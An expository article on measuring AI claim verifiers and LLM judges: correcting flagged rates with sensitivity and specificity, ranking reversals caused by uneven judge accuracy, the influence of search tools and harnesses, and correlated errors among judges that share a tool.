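Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. It flags 82 of the false claims and wrongly flags 27 of the 900 correct ones, or 3 per cent. About three in four of its 109 flags are therefore right, and 18 of the 891 claims it passes are false.

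Search failures account for 10 of those 18 claims, misreading for between four and five, and bad judgement for between three and four. Halving the search failures would let the verifier catch 4.6 more false claims, compared with 3.4 more if its final judgement were perfect.

Both assumptions need checking. Pages that are hard to find, such as poor scans, may also be hard to read. In that case the verifier correctly reads more than 95 per cent of the pages it does find, and the true catch rate is above 82 per cent. Multiplying the stages' success rates gives the exact catch rate if each stage is measured only on claims that got through the previous one.

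The other assumption fails if the verifier treats missing evidence as refutation. It would then flag the 10 false claims whose pages it can't find, raising its catch rate to 92 per cent. But if its search also fails on 10 per cent of the correct claims, it would flag those 90 too. Fewer than half of the roughly 206 claims it flagged would be false, but the change would still look like an improvement on a test that contained only planted errors.

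### Correcting the measured rate

A verifier often serves to estimate how many of a system's claims are false. The share it flags isn't that number, because it misses some false claims and flags some correct ones. Let $t$ be the true share of false claims. The sensitivity $s$ is the share of false claims that the verifier flags, and the specificity $c$ is the share of correct claims that it passes. The observed rate $p$, the share of all claims flagged, is then

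$$p = st + (1-c)(1-t)$$

Solving for $t$ gives the correction:

$$t = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

In the example, $(0.109 + 0.97 - 1) / (0.821 + 0.97 - 1) = 0.10$, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula for medical screening in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. (They count correct answers where this example counts false claims, so sensitivity and specificity swap places.)

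The raw figure of 10.9 per cent was close to the truth only because the 18 misses partly offset the 27 false alarms. The same verifier would flag 4.6 per cent of claims if 2 per cent were false, and 26.7 per cent if 30 per cent were false. The correction adjusts the total but doesn't correct individual verdicts, whereas the abstention method's bound limits errors among accepted verdicts.

The builder has to estimate $s$ and $c$ from labelled examples, which adds uncertainty. If the verifier checks $n$ claims and the labelled set contains $m_f$ false and $m_c$ correct ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

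$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{(1-t)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_c} + \dfrac{t^2\,s(1-s)}{m_f}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

With 1,000 claims and 200 labelled examples each of correct and false claims, the 95 per cent interval around the corrected estimate of 10 per cent is about 3.7 points either way. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate adds most to its width, because most claims are correct. Using 320 correct and 80 false examples instead narrows the interval to 3.4 points either way.

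If people labelled 400 randomly chosen claims and nobody ran the verifier, the interval would be narrower, at 2.9 points either way. The verifier improves the estimate only when it checks many more claims than people can. With 10,000 claims, the corrected estimate's interval shrinks to about 2.5 points either way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same trade-off with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone.

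### How a tool can reverse a ranking

Suppose a builder uses this verifier to compare two systems. System A is the one above, with 10 per cent false claims and a measured rate of 10.9 per cent. System B makes false claims 12 per cent of the time, and all of them rest on charts. The verifier reads charts badly and catches only 40 per cent of these, so B's measured rate is

$$0.12 \times 0.40 + 0.88 \times 0.03 = 0.074$$

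B is worse than A, but its uncorrected error rate of 7.4 per cent makes it look clearly better. Applying A's correction to both systems puts A at 10.0 per cent and B at 5.6, which widens B's false lead from 3.5 points to 4.4. The shared correction assumes that the verifier catches 82 per cent of false claims from either system, but it catches only 40 per cent of B's. With B's own sensitivity of 0.40, the formula gives the correct 12 per cent.

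The ranking therefore depends on the verifier's chart tool. If a better tool raised the verifier's catch rate on charts to 82 per cent, B would measure 12.5 per cent and fall behind A. The order changes once that catch rate reaches about 69 per cent, even if neither system changes.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that one correction can serve datasets with different shares of correct answers, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when those rates differ. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval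 of 19.4 to 49.3. The judges in this study had no tools, so uneven grading can reverse a ranking even without a problem with charts.

Correcting the two models' scores separately removed the false certainty but left an interval more than 100 points wide. The correction divides by $s + c - 1$, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. For System B the denominator would be 0.37, which would multiply an error in the measured rate by 2.7.

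Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat{t} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the rate in a human-labelled sample of that system's output, and the bracket is the difference between the judge's rates on the unlabelled claims and on the labelled sample. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor. PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, which is in the right direction but too large.

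A difference in $s + c - 1$ between the two systems gives some warning that a shared correction may distort the comparison, but similar values don't rule this out. On mathematics questions, the models were practically tied and their values didn't differ significantly, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. A builder comparing systems should label a sample from each one and measure prose, tables and charts separately within each sample.

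### What changes when the judge's tools change

Several benchmarks give direct evidence that a judge's tools affect its results. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had judges search the web to decide whether exam questions had already appeared online, then compared the judges' verdicts with human ones on 229 questions. GPT-5 was 71 per cent accurate with Google, 64 with Perplexity and 54 with Brave. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 while keeping Google changed accuracy by only one or two points.

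The choice of search engine would have a larger effect on the benchmark's actual finding, the share of exam questions that can be found online. People found 54 per cent of the questions online. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that GPT-5 flagged a little over a third of all the questions with Google but only about a tenth with Brave, so an audit using Brave could make a set of exam questions look almost free of leaks.

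The harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context, also matters. Lù and colleagues tested judges in several harnesses, and with the whole recording in one prompt and no tools. The table gives balanced accuracy for the harder test set.

| Judge | One prompt, no tools | OpenCode | Codex | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 77.2% | 80.9% | not tested |
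| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 71.6% | 51.2% |

Qwen was the better judge by 9 points without tools, but GPT-5.5 was better by about the same amount in Codex. The setup without tools, a single prompt, also used shrunken screenshots and, for Qwen, packed four of them into each image. Missing and unreadable replies counted as errors, which may explain part of Qwen's low score in OpenHands.

These differences would affect the scores of the agents being judged. If an agent succeeded on half of its tasks, Qwen's error rates from this test would put the agent's measured success rate at 66 per cent when Qwen read everything in one prompt and 55 per cent when Qwen worked in OpenCode.

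Smaller settings also affect results. In AJ-Bench, Shi and colleagues raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium, and its F1 as a judge rose from 72.4 to 76.0, then fell to 73.8 at high effort. Allowing DeepSeek-V3.2 more rounds of tool use raised its scores, especially when the original limit was low. The rule that defines success is another setting. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) describes one judge grading the same saved runs under two such rules to measure how much the rule alone changes the gap between agents.

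Changing only the model behind the judge sometimes makes little difference. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), regrading 3,384 answers with three other models changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points, because the judges only had to compare short answers with a reference. *EvoWeb* (2026) reports that three replacement models with the same browser tools each reversed the order of only two or three pairs of coding agents, all nearly tied. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) also found the broad ranking stable with capable judges, but the judges used different absolute scales, so a leaderboard shouldn't mix their scores.

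*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives every tested model the same Brave search because scores depend heavily on the search tool. This makes comparisons fairer by preventing a model from winning through a better search engine. However, it doesn't make the search tool accurate, and the ranking might differ with a different search engine.

### Freezing the evidence and repeating the test

If web results change between two tests, a builder can't tell whether a change in score comes from the verifier or the web. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compares searches run in July and August 2025 with repeats in September. For some AI search engines, the average popularity rank of the linked sites moved by as much as 40,000 places. The range of concepts in the results hardly changed, so new links don't always mean different evidence.

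A builder can compare versions of a verifier fairly by saving the whole collection of pages, with its dates and search index, and letting each version search it afresh. Saving the old tool returns isn't enough, because a new version may word its searches differently and need pages that the old one never opened. A log of every query, return and locator shows where two versions diverged. Tests on a saved collection can't detect whether a live search service has become worse, so the builder also needs a smaller test on the live web.

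The test needs repeating after any change to the model, prompt, harness, collection, a tool or its formatter. Running the old and new versions on the same claims shows which verdicts the change corrected and which it made wrong. Anyone publishing a score should also report the harness, search provider, limits, test date, and the verifier's sensitivity and specificity.

### Agreement between judges that share a tool

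Using several judges looks like a cheap substitute for human labels, but their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this with a standard formula for the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1 per cent of the items, about 51 cases, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten other judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and reports that using different model families or prompts didn't remove the shared errors.

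A shared tool is another reason verifiers make the same errors. Suppose two verifiers each miss 18 per cent of false claims, like the one in the worked example. If they were independent, both would miss 3 per cent of false claims. If they share one search but are otherwise independent, both miss nearly 11 per cent, because a page that the search fails to find is missing for both. By the formula above, nine such verifiers would be worth about 1.8 independent ones at catching false claims. A panel of these verifiers, however large, will unanimously pass at least 10 per cent of false claims.

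In Jeffries's archive study, misleading tool output led models from three companies to accept the same false answers, so a vote among them would have looked conclusive. A second verifier is more useful if it uses a different search engine or parser, or receives the original page. Even then, a builder should measure how often the two fail together on labelled claims.

### RealTiCheck and professional fact-checkers

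Very new claims have no established verdicts to test against, so the best comparison is with people who do their own research. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims less than 24 hours old. They compared the fact-checkers' verdicts with those of their own system, RealTiCheck, which searches the web for news about a claim and combines the evidence it finds.

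The results depend on how much of the evidence must support a claim before the system returns "supported". At a threshold of 75 per cent, the fact-checkers agreed with 88 per cent of its "supported" verdicts (its precision). A 25 per cent threshold gave the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims. The F1 was 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, but those claims were probably easier.

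All three figures measure performance on supported claims, so they show little about how well RealTiCheck catches false ones. They also depend on how common supported claims were in the test set. If 70 per cent of the claims in a test set are supported, a program that always answers "supported" has an F1 of 0.82 for that class. A builder repeating the study should also report the share of false claims that the verifier catches.

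On existing benchmarks, keeping only relevant documents improved RealTiCheck's macro-F1 by 14.7 per cent, and also restricting those documents to mainstream news brought the gain to 19.1 per cent. Simple majority voting among the documents often did worse than a chosen threshold. The fact-checkers' verdicts reflect only the evidence available when they were made. Rechecking the same claims a few months later would show how many of the disagreements with the system were the system's errors and how many were the fact-checkers'.
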